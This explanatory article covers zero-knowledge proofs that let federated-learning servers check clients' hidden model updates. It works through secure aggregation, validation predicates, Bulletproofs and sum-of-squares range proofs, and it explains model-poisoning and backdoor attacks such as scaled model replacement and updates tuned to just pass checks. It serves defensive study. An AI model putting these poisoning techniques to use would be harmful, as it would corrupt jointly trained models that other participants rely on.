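# Zero-knowledge proofs for checking private client updates in machine learning: which checks they support and what they cost

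## Federated learning, poisoned updates and secure aggregation

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes. Google researchers introduced the term in 2016 for phones and similar devices. Google has since used the method for its Gboard keyboard, and hospitals, banks and drug companies have tried it among themselves.

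A client's model update can reveal the data behind it, so clients often use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. This also lets a client send a harmful update without anyone seeing it. With a zero-knowledge proof, a client can convince the server that its hidden update passes some test while revealing nothing else about it.

### One round of training

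*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, describes a round of training in five steps. The server picks some clients and sends them the current model, each client trains it on its own data, and the server collects the results and uses them to adjust the model. When the clients are phones, a round typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices out of a population of a million or more, and training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds.

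Write w for the current model, a list of d numbers, and suppose that n clients take part. Client i trains w on its data, arrives at a slightly different list wᵢ, and sends the difference uᵢ = wᵢ − w. This is its update, and it too has d entries, often millions of them. The server then computes

w_new = w + (η/n)(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ),

where η is a step size. If η = 1, the new model is simply the average of the clients' models. Some systems weight each client by the size of its dataset, and some have clients send a plain gradient (the direction in which the error rises fastest, so that the server moves the model the opposite way) in place of a difference. In all these variants the server needs only a sum.

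### How an update gives data away

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives an example from phone keyboards. A model that predicts the next word commonly has, for each word in its vocabulary, at least one parameter whose gradient is non-zero only if the user typed that word. Anyone who holds the update can tell which words the user typed by looking for these non-zero entries.

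Simple algebra can recover training images from a gradient. Suppose the first layer of the network is fully connected and uses the ReLU activation, which passes on positive values and turns the rest into zero. For a single training example x, the gradient of a unit's weights is c·x and the gradient of its bias is c, where c is unknown, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives x. If the weight gradient is (1, 2) and the bias gradient is 0.5, the example was (2, 4). In a batch, the gradients of many examples add up, and the division works only at a unit that a single example has activated. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) addresses this by subtracting each recovered example from the gradient, which leaves other units with only one example, and repeating. By observing one round of honest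 training, the attack recovered 94 to 100 per cent of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images.

Their attack needs that particular first layer and a client that sends the gradient of one batch. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, studied attacks that adjust a guessed image until its gradient matches the observed one. They judged that a server that follows the protocol is unlikely to reconstruct pictures this way from modern image models, even from a batch of one. The two results are compatible because Valadi and colleagues excluded closed-form attacks like the division above, as well as attackers who have a generative model of similar data. The risk depends on the architecture and on what the attacker already knows, and an institution may find it hard to assess in advance. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish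 pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a joint model of readmission after heart failure. The privacy regulator concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that such attacks could expose, and the project did not continue.

### Masks that cancel

Secure aggregation removes the need to make that assessment for each update, because the server learns the sum of the clients' updates and nothing else about any one of them. *SoK* (Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways to build it, including masking, homomorphic encryption (arithmetic on encrypted numbers), secure multi-party computation, and trusted hardware. Single-server systems commonly use the form of masking that Bonawitz and colleagues proposed.

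Every pair of clients agrees on a random mask for each of the d entries in an update. One client adds the mask to its entry and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel in the sum. Arithmetic is modulo some number R, so counting starts again at 0 after R − 1. Suppose three clients each have an update with a single entry, a whole number from 0 to 33. The sum is at most 99, so R = 100 is large enough. Clients 1 and 2 agree on the mask 61, clients 1 and 3 on 38, and clients 2 and 3 on 90.

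| Client | Update | Masks | Message sent (mod 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +61 +38 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | −61 +90 | 41 |
| 3 | 7 | −38 −90 | 79 |
| Total | 24 | 0 | 124, which wraps to 24 |

The server adds 4, 41 and 79 and gets 24, the true sum. The separate messages tell it nothing more, because the masks are uniformly random and any message from 0 to 99 was equally likely whatever the update. (If clients 1 and 2 told the server their updates, it could find client 3's by subtraction. No protocol that reveals the sum can prevent that.)

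Now suppose client 3 is malicious and submits 70 instead of 7. Its message becomes 70 − 38 − 90 = −58, which wraps to 42. The server receives 4, 41 and 42 and computes 87, so the average is 29 when it should have been 8. The message 42 looks no more suspicious than 79 did. The total doesn't reveal the attack either, since three honest clients with 29 each would also produce 87. Nothing in this protocol forces a client to stay within the agreed range of 0 to 33.

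### Degrading a model and planting a backdoor

A client can use one oversized update to plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that leaves the joint model performing normally except on inputs the attacker chose. An image classifier might, for instance, label cars with a racing stripe as birds. Late in training the honest updates are small, so a client that wants to move the model by some chosen Δ can submit (n/η)Δ, which the averaging formula shrinks back to Δ. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) called this model replacement. In its experiments, one attacker selected in one round brought the joint model to 100 per cent accuracy on the backdoor task. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) repeated the single-round attack with one malicious client among the 30 or 40 in a round. That client scaled its update by a factor of 30 on a digit-recognition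 task and 100 on an image task.

Other attackers only want to stop the model from learning or to lower its overall accuracy. Lycklama and colleagues point out that the operator eventually notices these untargeted attacks because accuracy stops improving. A backdoor is harder to notice because it doesn't have this effect. The distinction works well enough for most purposes, though it is a little blurred, since an attack on a feature that happens to occur in every test example degrades the whole model.

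Attackers also differ in what they can manipulate. In data poisoning, a client follows the training procedure but uses corrupted data, such as examples with false labels. In model poisoning, it ignores the procedure and submits any update it likes. Model poisoning can achieve anything data poisoning can, often with far fewer clients. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed 8 compromised clients to reach 50 per cent backdoor accuracy by model replacement, compared with 400 by data poisoning.

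A harmful update need not be large. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) reviews attacks that distort the average while keeping every entry within the spread of the honest entries, or the whole update within a set distance of the honest ones. A server that can read the updates may be able to counter these attacks by comparing the updates with one another or with a trusted example. Under secure aggregation, the server cannot detect an anomalous update or trace it to its sender, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded that the protocol makes their attack easier.

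### Fields, shares and commitments

Most of the cryptographic tools used in proofs about hidden updates work in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, for a prime p, with addition and multiplication modulo p. Every number except 0 has a multiplicative inverse, so division works as well.

Model weights are signed fractions, so the client has to encode them as whole numbers modulo p. In fixed-point encoding, used in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) among others, the client multiplies each weight by a fixed scale, rounds to a whole number, and represents a negative number −k as p − k. With a scale of 1,024, a change of −0.031 becomes −31.744, which rounds to −32 and is represented as p − 32. Sums of encoded numbers decode correctly as long as they do not wrap around p. Products include the scale twice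 and grow quickly. In a field with p = 101, the vector (10, 1) has squared length 100 + 1 = 101, which wraps to 0, so a test that ignores wrapping would treat the vector as having length zero. A sound test needs a field large enough for the largest possible result and a guarantee that the original entries were in range.

Secret sharing splits a number among several parties so that any group below a set size learns nothing about it. In additive sharing, the shares are random numbers that sum to the secret modulo p, and all of them are needed to rebuild it. Shamir's scheme lets any t of the n parties rebuild the secret. The owner draws a random polynomial of degree t − 1 whose value at 0 is the secret, and gives party i its value at i. For example, if t = 2, p = 101 and the secret is 7, the owner might draw the line 7 + 5x. Parties 1, 2 and 3 then receive 12, 17 and 22, and any two of them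 can work out the line and therefore the secret.

Parties can add shares without communicating. If a second secret, 12, lies on the line 12 + 20x, its shares are 32, 52 and 72. Each party adds its two shares and gets 44, 69 or 94, which are points on the line 19 + 25x, whose value at 0 is the sum 19. Parties can also multiply their shares by a public constant without communicating, but multiplying two secrets is harder. If each party multiplied its two shares, they would get 81, 76 and 69 modulo 101, and a line through the first two of these gives 86 at 0, while the true product is 84. The product of two lines is a parabola, so recovering it takes three shares, and every further multiplication raises the degree again. With additive shares, local multiplication fails because the product contains cross terms such as s₁r₂, whose factors are held by different parties. To multiply, parties must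 either exchange messages or use data prepared in advance, so the resources a test needs depend heavily on its number of multiplications.

Masked aggregation already relies on Shamir shares, because phones lose their connection. If client 3 in the example disconnects before sending anything, the server adds 4 and 41 and gets 45 instead of 17, since the masks 38 and 90 no longer cancel. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, the clients hold shares of one another's mask secrets, so the remaining clients can help the server rebuild those two masks and remove them. But if client 3 was only slow and its message 79 now arrives, the server can add back 38 + 90 and recover the update, 7. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask, and honest clients release shares of a client's pairwise masks or of its private mask, but never both.

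In secure aggregation with 16-bit entries, 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, each client sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without masking. Most of the increase comes from using 26 bits for each masked entry, so that the sum of all clients' entries fits. The server's work grows with the square of the number of clients. A later protocol, SecAgg+, has each client share masks with only a few others, which reduces this growth to n log n for n clients, according to *DisAgg* (2026).

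A commitment is a short value that fixes a secret without revealing it. It must be hiding, so that nobody can work out the secret from it, and binding, so that the owner cannot later claim to have committed to something else. The usual choice here is the Pedersen commitment. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026) write it, in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, as

C = m·G + o·H,

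where m is the secret, o is a random number called the opening, and G and H are public elements of a group in which nobody can feasibly work out how many times G goes into H. Two such commitments add up to a commitment to the sum of the secrets: C₁ + C₂ = (m₁ + m₂)·G + (o₁ + o₂)·H. The server can thus add the clients' commitments and hold a commitment to the sum of the updates, which fits secure aggregation neatly.

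### What a zero-knowledge proof guarantees

In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement about a secret is true. Here the prover is a client, the secret is its update, and the statement is that the update passes the server's test. The proof must have three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces an honest verifier. Soundness means that a cheating prover fails, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Formally, this requires that an algorithm without the secret, called a simulator, can produce messages that look just like those of a real proof, which implies that the real messages do not reveal the secret.

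A Pedersen commitment hides its content so thoroughly that, for every possible value m, some opening o fits it. The statement "this commitment can be opened to a small number" is therefore true of every commitment, and proving it would not show that the client committed to a small number. For soundness, the client must prove that it knows such an opening, so systems built on these commitments use proofs of knowledge.

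Many proofs are also non-interactive, meaning that the client sends only one message, which suits phones that may soon be offline. These proofs need an extra assumption, either that a hash function behaves like a source of random numbers or that somebody generated a set of public parameters beforehand. In some systems those parameters come from secrets that could be used to forge proofs, so everyone must trust that whoever made them has destroyed the secrets.

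### Whom the parties trust

A semi-honest (or honest-but-curious) party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may send anything. Proofs about updates are needed because clients may be malicious. Assumptions about the server vary more, and they change what a protocol needs. The masking protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues is secure against a semi-honest server if rebuilding a secret takes more than half of the clients. The threshold rises to two thirds if the server may lie about which clients have dropped out, and to four fifths if it can also read some clients' memory.

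A protocol may trust the server in one respect but not in another. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows for a malicious server that will do anything to recover an update, but assumes that it checks updates honestly, since it has no reason to let a bad one into its own model. Lesaignoux and colleagues assume nearly the opposite. Their server reads every update in the clear and may cheat when combining them, so the server has to produce proofs for the clients.

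The other main design choice is the number of servers. If two or more servers do not collude, a client can give each one a share of its update, and the servers can check and add the updates by secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute on private inputs and learn only the result. Lycklama and colleagues acknowledge that this allows more efficient protocols, but they consider the required trust hard to arrange in practice, and they design for a single server, which is the usual setup. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also use one server and have the clients check one another's proofs under its supervision.

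The survey by Avent and colleagues, which grew out of a June 2019 workshop at Google, named two uses for verifiable computation in federated learning. The server could prove to clients that it had aggregated correctly, and clients could prove to the server that their inputs followed the rules, for instance that a value lay within a certain range. By then, general proof systems could produce proofs of a few hundred bytes that a verifier could check in milliseconds, though generating them still took heavy computation. In discussing backdoors, the survey proposed as future work that users prove their updates have "pre-specified properties". It also observed that range proofs, if made efficient enough, could allow a limit on the size of updates to be enforced under secure aggregation. Two years later, Lycklama and colleagues had built a system based on range proofs, and Roy Chowdhury and colleagues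 had built one that supports any test expressible as a public arithmetic circuit, a computation made of additions and multiplications in a finite field.

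## What a validation predicate is and what a proof of it shows

A server that cannot see the updates has to fix its test in advance. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues call this test a validation predicate, Valid(u), which returns 1 if the update u passes and 0 if it fails. The simplest example is a norm bound, in which the server announces a number ρ and Valid(u) = 1 when the length of u is below ρ. The predicate is public, so every client can run it on its own update before sending anything.

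### Secure aggregation with verified inputs

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues define secure aggregation with verified inputs (SAVI) by what the server receives at the end of a round. Let C be the clients in the round and H the honest ones among them. The protocol must output the sum of the updates of some set V of clients such that, except with negligible probability,

Valid(uᵢ) = 1 for every client i in V, and H ⊆ V ⊆ C.

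The sum therefore contains every honest client's update, plus the updates of any malicious clients who submitted something that passes.

In the masking example, three clients have updates 5, 12 and 7. If Valid(u) = 1 only for whole numbers from 0 to 33 and client 3 submits 70, a SAVI protocol must output 17, the sum of the other two updates. If client 3 submits 33 instead, the output is 50, which the definition allows because 33 passes.

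The definition assumes that honest clients' updates pass the test. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that a client can check this beforehand and has no reason to join the round if its update fails. The promise to include every honest client therefore covers only those whose updates pass. A hospital with unusual patients might compute a large update in good faith, and a tight ρ would exclude it.

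The privacy condition uses a simulator, as the definition of zero knowledge does. Given only the list of honest clients and the sum of their updates, the simulator must produce messages that look just like those the server and the malicious clients see in a real run. These parties therefore learn nothing about an honest update except that it passes and whatever the honest sum reveals. The simulator gets the honest sum rather than the protocol's output because malicious clients can always subtract their own updates from the output. For example, client 3 can subtract its 33 from 50 to get 17. The condition also forbids the server from leaving out honest clients to obtain the sum of a smaller group. In EIFFeL, which Roy Chowdhury and colleagues built to meet this definition, a wrongly excluded client can use a public record to prove that it should have been included, and the other clients then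 stop the round.

### Detecting a bad update and removing it

Some systems can detect an invalid update but cannot remove it from the sum, so the server has to abandon the round. A single malicious client can then block training. If 1 per cent of the population is malicious and the server picks 500 clients at random, only about one round in 150 has no malicious client. The operator could ban the offender and start again, but the attacker can spoil one round with each identity it controls. Rizzini and colleagues compared 13 verifiable systems and found that none fully deals with attackers who enrol under many identities.

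RoFL, the range-proof system of Lycklama and colleagues, detects invalid updates but does not remove them. Its last step cancels random values that all the clients have contributed, and Roy Chowdhury and colleagues point out that one invalid input is enough to spoil the result. Removal can also require a stronger assumption about the clients than detection does. EIFFeL removes invalid updates if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious, but can only detect them if the share is between a third and a half.

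*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal in terms of how malicious clients can influence the result. Let Z be the set of possible inputs, and suppose that the server follows the protocol and that the numbers of malicious clients and dropouts stay within fixed limits. The protocol is robust if the server always obtains the sum of the inputs of the honest clients who stayed online and some m inputs from Z, where m is the number of malicious clients. A malicious client can therefore affect the result only as it could by following the protocol with an input of its choice. Disruption resistance is the same property when Z contains only the inputs that the operator considers valid, which in *Armadillo* are the vectors whose length and largest entry stay within set bounds.

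In the three-client example, disruption resistance ensures that client 3 can only bring the sum to a value between 17 and 50. With robustness alone, and Z containing every number from 0 to 99, client 3 could not crash the round but could still submit 70 and bring the sum to 87. A system that validates inputs but isn't robust would keep 70 out of the sum, but client 3 could end the round by submitting it.

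Unlike the SAVI definition, Ma and colleagues' definition covers honest clients who lose their connection, although Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider it straightforward to extend SAVI to cover them. However, EIFFeL protects honest clients' updates from a malicious server, while Armadillo protects them only from a semi-honest one.

### Tying the proof to the value in the sum

Suppose client 3 commits to 7, proves that the committed number lies between 0 and 33, then masks 70 instead and sends the result, 42. The proof is valid, but the sum is wrong because the proof is about 7 and the message contains 70. The commitment prevents client 3 from replacing the 7 later, but nothing ensures that 42 is the masked form of 7.

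The client therefore has to prove that it computed the message from the committed update. In ACORN, a 2023 system that Rizzini and colleagues describe, each client proves that it masked its update correctly and ties both the mask and the update to commitments. Further proofs cover the size of the committed update. The client has to prove that it used the right mask as well as the right update. Client 3's masks, −38 and −90, add up to 72 modulo 100, and 7 + 72 gives the honest message, 79. If client 3 could choose any mask, it could claim that 42 is 7 + 35. The other clients' masks would still cancel against 72, and the server would again get 87.

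Armadillo secures both parts. Each client encrypts its update x as

y = A·s + e + Δ·x (modulo a prime q),

where s is the client's secret key, e is a small random error, and the matrix A and the factor Δ are public. The server adds up the encrypted updates and decrypts the total with the sum of the keys, which a small committee of clients helps it to compute from secret shares. Each client proves that y has this form for the x and s to which it committed, and that the committee's shares belong to the same s. The equation for y is really d equations, one for each entry, but the client needs only one proof. It treats the two sides as the coefficients of two polynomials and compares their values at a random point. Two different vectors of length d agree there with probability at most d/q, which is negligible because q has 253 bits.

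Other designs avoid the linking proof by using the same object for the check and for the sum. In EIFFeL, clients check shares of an update and later add up the same shares. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) adopts the LZKSA framework, in which the encrypted update that is added to the sum is also the commitment.

Binding makes it harder to prove that a protocol is private. Privacy proofs for masking protocols with a malicious server usually use a simulator that changes the output of a hash function after the set of online clients is known. If clients have already committed to that output and proved statements about it, the simulator can't change it without breaking the commitment. Ma and colleagues note that RoFL and one version of ACORN claim privacy against a malicious server without a formal proof, and they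 claim only semi-honest security for Armadillo. They add that a protocol might still combine binding with provable privacy against a malicious server, for instance if the simulator can reopen the commitments with a special key.

### Which data a check can use

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues describe EIFFeL as a way to enforce "arbitrary integrity checks". The word "arbitrary" applies to the computation a check performs, not to the data it reads, and it doesn't imply that an update that passes the check is safe.

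In Rizzini and colleagues' formal model, a claim is a predicate over public inputs, and the prover supports it with private information that the verifier lacks. A client can therefore prove a statement about its own secrets and public values, but not one that depends on someone else's secret. It can prove that its update is shorter than 10, or that it points in roughly the same direction as a published vector. It cannot prove that its update is shorter than twice the median length of the other updates, because secure aggregation hides those lengths from it. It also cannot prove that its update improves accuracy on a dataset that the server keeps private.

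A server can work around the restriction by publishing a value computed from its data, such as a threshold. But attackers can read the threshold and run Valid themselves, so they can adjust a harmful update until it just passes. Lesaignoux and colleagues try to keep this kind of feedback from attackers by hiding which clients the aggregator rejected and how many. Their system can also prove how similar each update is to the sum of all updates, because the prover is the aggregator, which sees every update. Under secure aggregation, no party sees them all.

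When a predicate contains the server's secrets, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that several servers compute Valid(u) together. They leave to future work a single-server solution and a general framework for rules that compare clients with one another.

### What a check costs as a circuit

An arithmetic circuit can carry out any computation of fixed size. If a and b are bits, 1 − a is "not a" and ab is "a and b", and these operations are enough to build any digital circuit. The difficulty is that the resulting arithmetic circuit can be large.

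As with secret shares, the main overhead in most of these proof systems comes from multiplying secrets by secrets. If the public vector is (2, 1) and the secret update is (3, 4), computing the inner product 2·3 + 1·4 = 10 doesn't multiply any secrets together. Computing the squared length, 3·3 + 4·4 = 25, requires two such multiplications, or d for an update with d entries.

Comparisons take more computation to prove because a finite field has no natural order. Modulo 101, for example, 100 and −1 are the same number, so a circuit typically has to split a number into bits before it can test whether it is small. Lesaignoux and colleagues explain that the circuit must also process every bit, since stopping early would reveal where two numbers first differ. Sorting and finding medians take many comparisons, so the researchers avoided the coordinate-wise median and Krum, a rule that selects the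 update closest to its neighbours, and chose a similarity score with a threshold.

Rewriting a check can make its circuit smaller. Suppose an update is valid if some value t equals one of c₁, …, c_k. Testing for equality is awkward in a circuit, so Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compute the product (t − c₁)(t − c₂)…(t − c_k), which is zero exactly when t equals one of these values. They assume that a predicate's size grows in proportion to d, and found that this held for the published defences they tested.

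The number of multiplications also affects soundness. In the proof system that EIFFeL uses, a false statement about a circuit with M multiplications passes with probability at most (2M − 2)/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. With fewer than 40,000 multiplications and a 56-bit field, as in EIFFeL's experiments, this bound is about one in a trillion.

### A valid update can still be harmful

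Even a perfect proof that Valid(u) = 1 does not show how the client produced u. Rizzini and colleagues observe that a client can always skip training and sample a vector that satisfies the constraints. For a norm bound, it can draw d random numbers and scale them down until the vector's length is just below ρ. It can also submit all zeros and receive the joint model without contributing anything. An attacker can train a backdoor and shrink the resulting update to the permitted length without changing its direction.

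If the predicate also requires the update to resemble a published reference vector, an attacker can still start from that vector and add a harmful component until the update is about to fail the test. The Min-Max attack, which Roy Chowdhury and colleagues include in their experiments, automates a similar search. The attacker is assumed to know the honest updates. It moves its own update as far as possible in a harmful direction while keeping its distance from every honest update no greater than the largest distance between any two honest updates.

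These checks can still limit the damage. The single-round backdoors of Lycklama and colleagues relied on greatly enlarged updates, and a norm bound close to the size of honest updates rules those out. The protection depends on the predicate. Better cryptography can make the check more efficient or more private, but it doesn't change which updates pass.

### Four claims a client can prove

A server can also ask clients for evidence of more than an update's admissibility. Rizzini and colleagues sort what clients prove into four claims and count how many of the 13 systems they examine support each. Seven systems use zero-knowledge proofs and six use trusted hardware.

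| Claim | What the client proves | Systems | Cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data binding | The update is associated with a dataset to which the client committed earlier | 2 | Size of the dataset |
| Training correctness | The declared training procedure, starting from the previous model, produces this update | 6 | Passes over the data × size of the dataset × d |
| Admissibility | The update satisfies announced constraints, such as a norm bound | 5 | d |
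| Uniqueness | The evidence belongs to this round | 1 | Constant |

Valid(u) = 1 means that the update u is admissible. Admissibility and data binding don't imply each other, because a client can commit to a real dataset and submit an unrelated vector, or submit an acceptable vector without having any data.

Uniqueness prevents a client from submitting an old update with its old proof. Proving it alongside the other claims adds little overhead. In Armadillo, the random challenges in a proof come from a hash whose inputs include the client's identity and the current round's public parameters, so no other client can reuse the proof, and no client can reuse it in a later round.

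Training correctness is the strongest of the four claims and takes by far the most resources to check. Only two of the six systems that support it use zero-knowledge proofs, both for very small models. Training correctness implies admissibility only if the declared procedure includes the constraint, for example by clipping every update to a maximum length. It also needs data binding, because otherwise a client can run the correct procedure on made-up data.

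A client that proves both claims has shown that it produced its update by running the declared procedure on the registered data. Rizzini and colleagues point out that the client can still poison the model if the data it registered is harmful. For example, it could commit to pictures of striped cars labelled as birds and train on them as instructed. The two claims do limit the attacker to data poisoning, which needed far more compromised clients than model replacement in an experiment by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. A norm bound alone would narrow the difference in how many compromised clients the two attacks need.

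## How a client proves that its update is small

A norm bound B can limit an update x = (x₁, …, x_d) in two ways. An L2 bound limits its length, so the client must prove that x₁² + … + x_d² ≤ B². An L-infinity bound limits every entry separately, so the client must prove that no entry is below −B or above B. The update (3, −4, 5) has length √50, about 7.07, and its largest entry is 5.

Both bounds are inequalities, and a client working in a finite field has to turn them into equations that only small numbers can satisfy. Clients do this either by writing a number in binary or by writing the gap between the number and the bound as a sum of squares.

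### Writing the number in binary

Suppose the client has committed to a number v and must prove that it lies between 0 and 2ⁿ − 1. It commits to n further numbers b₀, …, bₙ₋₁, the binary digits of v, and proves that

v = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹bₙ₋₁

and that bᵢ(bᵢ − 1) = 0 for every i. In a field, a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so each bᵢ must be 0 or 1. The sum therefore cannot exceed 2ⁿ − 1, provided that 2ⁿ is smaller than q, the number of elements in the field.

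With six binary digits, the client can prove that 33 (100001) is between 0 and 63, but it cannot do this for 70, which needs a seventh digit. For a range that ends elsewhere, such as 0 to 33 in the masking example, the client can show that v and 33 − v can both be written in six digits. This rules out 40, because 33 − 40 = −7, which the field represents as q − 7, far too large for six digits. The server can compute a commitment to 33 − v from the commitment to v because Pedersen commitments can be added. If an entry is between −32 and 31, adding 32 gives a number between 0 and 63, which can be checked in the same way.

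Older proofs of this kind grew in proportion to n. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2017) reduced their size to 2 log₂ n + 9 group and field elements. It was designed to hide the amounts in cryptocurrency payments while showing that no amount was negative. RoFL, ACORN and Armadillo all build on its technique, which relies on Pedersen commitments and needs no trusted setup. The technique combines all the equations into one and then proves that equation with very little communication.

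### Combining many equations into one

A number with n binary digits gives n equations of the form b(b − 1) = 0, and an update with a million entries gives a million times as many. Adding the equations together is unsafe because errors can cancel. If a cheating client's first equation is off by 5 and its second by −5, the sum is still zero. So after the client makes its commitments, the verifier picks a random r from the field and multiplies the equations by 1, r, r² and so on before adding them. The errors then add up to 5 − 5r, which is zero only if r = 1.

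In general, if k equations have errors e₁, …, e_k that are not all zero, the combined error is e₁ + e₂r + … + e_k rᵏ⁻¹. A non-zero polynomial of degree k − 1 has at most k − 1 roots, so the client escapes detection with probability at most (k − 1)/q. Cryptographers call this the Schwartz–Zippel test, after a lemma that gives a similar limit for polynomials in several variables. With a million equations and Armadillo's 253-bit field, the probability is about 2⁻²³². (The random-point comparison in Armadillo's encryption proof is the same test.)

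The client must not know r in advance. If it knew r would be 7, it could choose errors of 7 and −1, which would cancel because 7 − 1·7 = 0. In a non-interactive proof, the client computes r itself as a hash of its commitments, so changing a commitment also changes r. When one proof draws on several commitments at once, a client could also move a value from one commitment to another without changing their sum. Armadillo, by Ma and colleagues, prevents this by multiplying each commitment by its own random number before adding them.

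### Halving an inner product

The client can arrange the combined equation as an inner product of two secret vectors, ⟨a, b⟩ = a₁b₁ + … + a_m b_m. In a range proof, one vector holds the digits and the other holds the digits minus one, each multiplied by its power of r, with some extra terms for the remaining conditions. The client can commit to a whole vector at once, using

C = a₁G₁ + … + a_m G_m + oH,

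where every entry has its own public group element Gⱼ. This commitment is 32 bytes long however many entries a has.

To prove the value of ⟨a, b⟩, the client could send both vectors, but that would take 2m numbers and reveal them. Bulletproofs replaces them with vectors half as long. Call the first and second halves a_L and a_R, and likewise b_L and b_R. The verifier picks a random x, and the client computes

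a′ = x·a_L + x⁻¹·a_R and b′ = x⁻¹·b_L + x·b_R.

Multiplying out gives

⟨a′, b′⟩ = ⟨a, b⟩ + x²⟨a_L, b_R⟩ + x⁻²⟨a_R, b_L⟩.

Before the verifier picks x, the client sends two group elements that commit to the two cross terms. The verifier combines these with the old commitment to get a commitment to the shorter vectors and their inner product. For example, if a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 4), the inner product is 11 and the cross terms are 1·4 = 4 and 2·3 = 6. With x = 2 and ordinary fractions in place of field arithmetic, a′ = 3 and b′ = 9.5. Their product is 28.5, which equals 11 + 4·4 + 6/4. A client that claimed an inner product of 12 would have to commit to false cross terms that happened to fit the x the verifier picked next.

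The two parties repeat this until each vector has one entry, which the client then sends. Vectors with 2²⁰ entries, about a million, take 20 rounds, so the client sends 40 group elements and 2 numbers. The computation still grows in proportion to m. Bünz and colleagues put the prover's work at about 8m multiplications of a group element by a number, and they reduce the verifier's to one combined calculation with about 2m terms. A server with many clients can do most of that calculation once for all the proofs, because all clients use the same elements Gⱼ.

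The halving argument by itself is not zero-knowledge, because the last two numbers depend on the secret vectors. In Armadillo, the client first commits to two random vectors f and g. It then receives a random number c and runs the argument on a + c·f and b + c·g, which look random. Their inner product is ⟨a, b⟩ + c·t₁ + c²·t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are numbers the client committed to before it learned c, so the verifier can still check the value of ⟨a, b⟩.

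### One proof for all the entries

Proof size grows with the logarithm of the vector's length, so a joint proof for many numbers is hardly longer than a proof for one. *Bulletproofs*, an article by Blockstream, where two of the co-authors worked, gives sizes of 738 bytes for two ranges, 802 for four and 866 for eight. Each doubling adds one round of halving, which adds two 32-byte group elements to the proof. Eight of the older 64-bit proofs took more than 40,000 bytes.

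To prove that every entry of an update is small, RoFL puts the bits of all d entries into one vector. For entries of n bits each, the proof has 2(log₂ n + log₂ d) + 4 group elements, according to Lycklama and colleagues, which is 52 for 2²⁰ (about a million) entries of 16 bits. But RoFL also needs a separate commitment to every entry, so the client's whole message still grows with d. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reports that the commitments alone would take more than 33 MB for 2²⁰ entries, and instead commits to the entire update at once.

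Binary digits also add computation, because a 16-bit entry takes up 16 places in the vector and both parties' work grows with the vector's length. Bell and colleagues use digits only when every entry is 0 or 1, as when the vector marks which items a user has picked. For wider ranges they use squares, which need four places per entry whatever the range.

### Writing the gap as a sum of squares

A sum of squares of whole numbers is never negative. The converse also holds: Lagrange proved that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares, some of which may be zero. An update therefore satisfies the L2 bound exactly when there are whole numbers a₁, …, a₄ such that

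x₁² + … + x_d² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + a₄² = B².

For example, the update x = (3, −4, 5) is within the length limit B = 10 because its squares sum to 9 + 16 + 25 = 50, which is less than B² = 100. The client writes the gap as a sum of four squares, 100 − 50 = 50 = 7² + 1² + 0² + 0². It then appends 7, 1, 0 and 0 to the update to get v = (3, −4, 5, 7, 1, 0, 0) and proves that ⟨v, v⟩ = 100. It keeps the 7 and the 1 secret because they would reveal the update's length. If the update were (9, −4, 5), its squares would sum to 122, and the client would need four integer squares that add up to −22, which is impossible. Honest clients can find their four squares quickly even when the gap is very large.

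The halving argument works with two separately committed vectors and doesn't check that they are equal. A cheating client could commit to (50, 0, 0, …) and (2, 0, 0, …), whose inner product is also 100. So the client must also prove that the two copies of v are the same, using another Schwartz–Zippel test that combines the differences between matching entries into one equation.

An L-infinity bound needs an equation for each entry, with its own extra numbers, and here it pays to use three squares. Three are not always enough for B² − x². If B = 4 and x = 3, the gap is 7, which is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 and cannot be written with fewer squares. Legendre showed that the only numbers that need four are those of the form 4ᵃ(8b + 7). The odd ones among them leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, while 4(B² − x²) + 1 always leaves 1. Armadillo therefore uses the identity

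4x² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² = 4B² + 1.

For x = 3 and B = 10, the right side is 401 and 4x² is 36. The difference is 365, which equals 18² + 5² + 4². An entry of 11 would make 4x² equal to 484, which is more than 401, so no sum of squares could make up the difference. In the example with B = 4 and x = 3, the client needs three squares that add up to 29, such as 5², 2² and 0².

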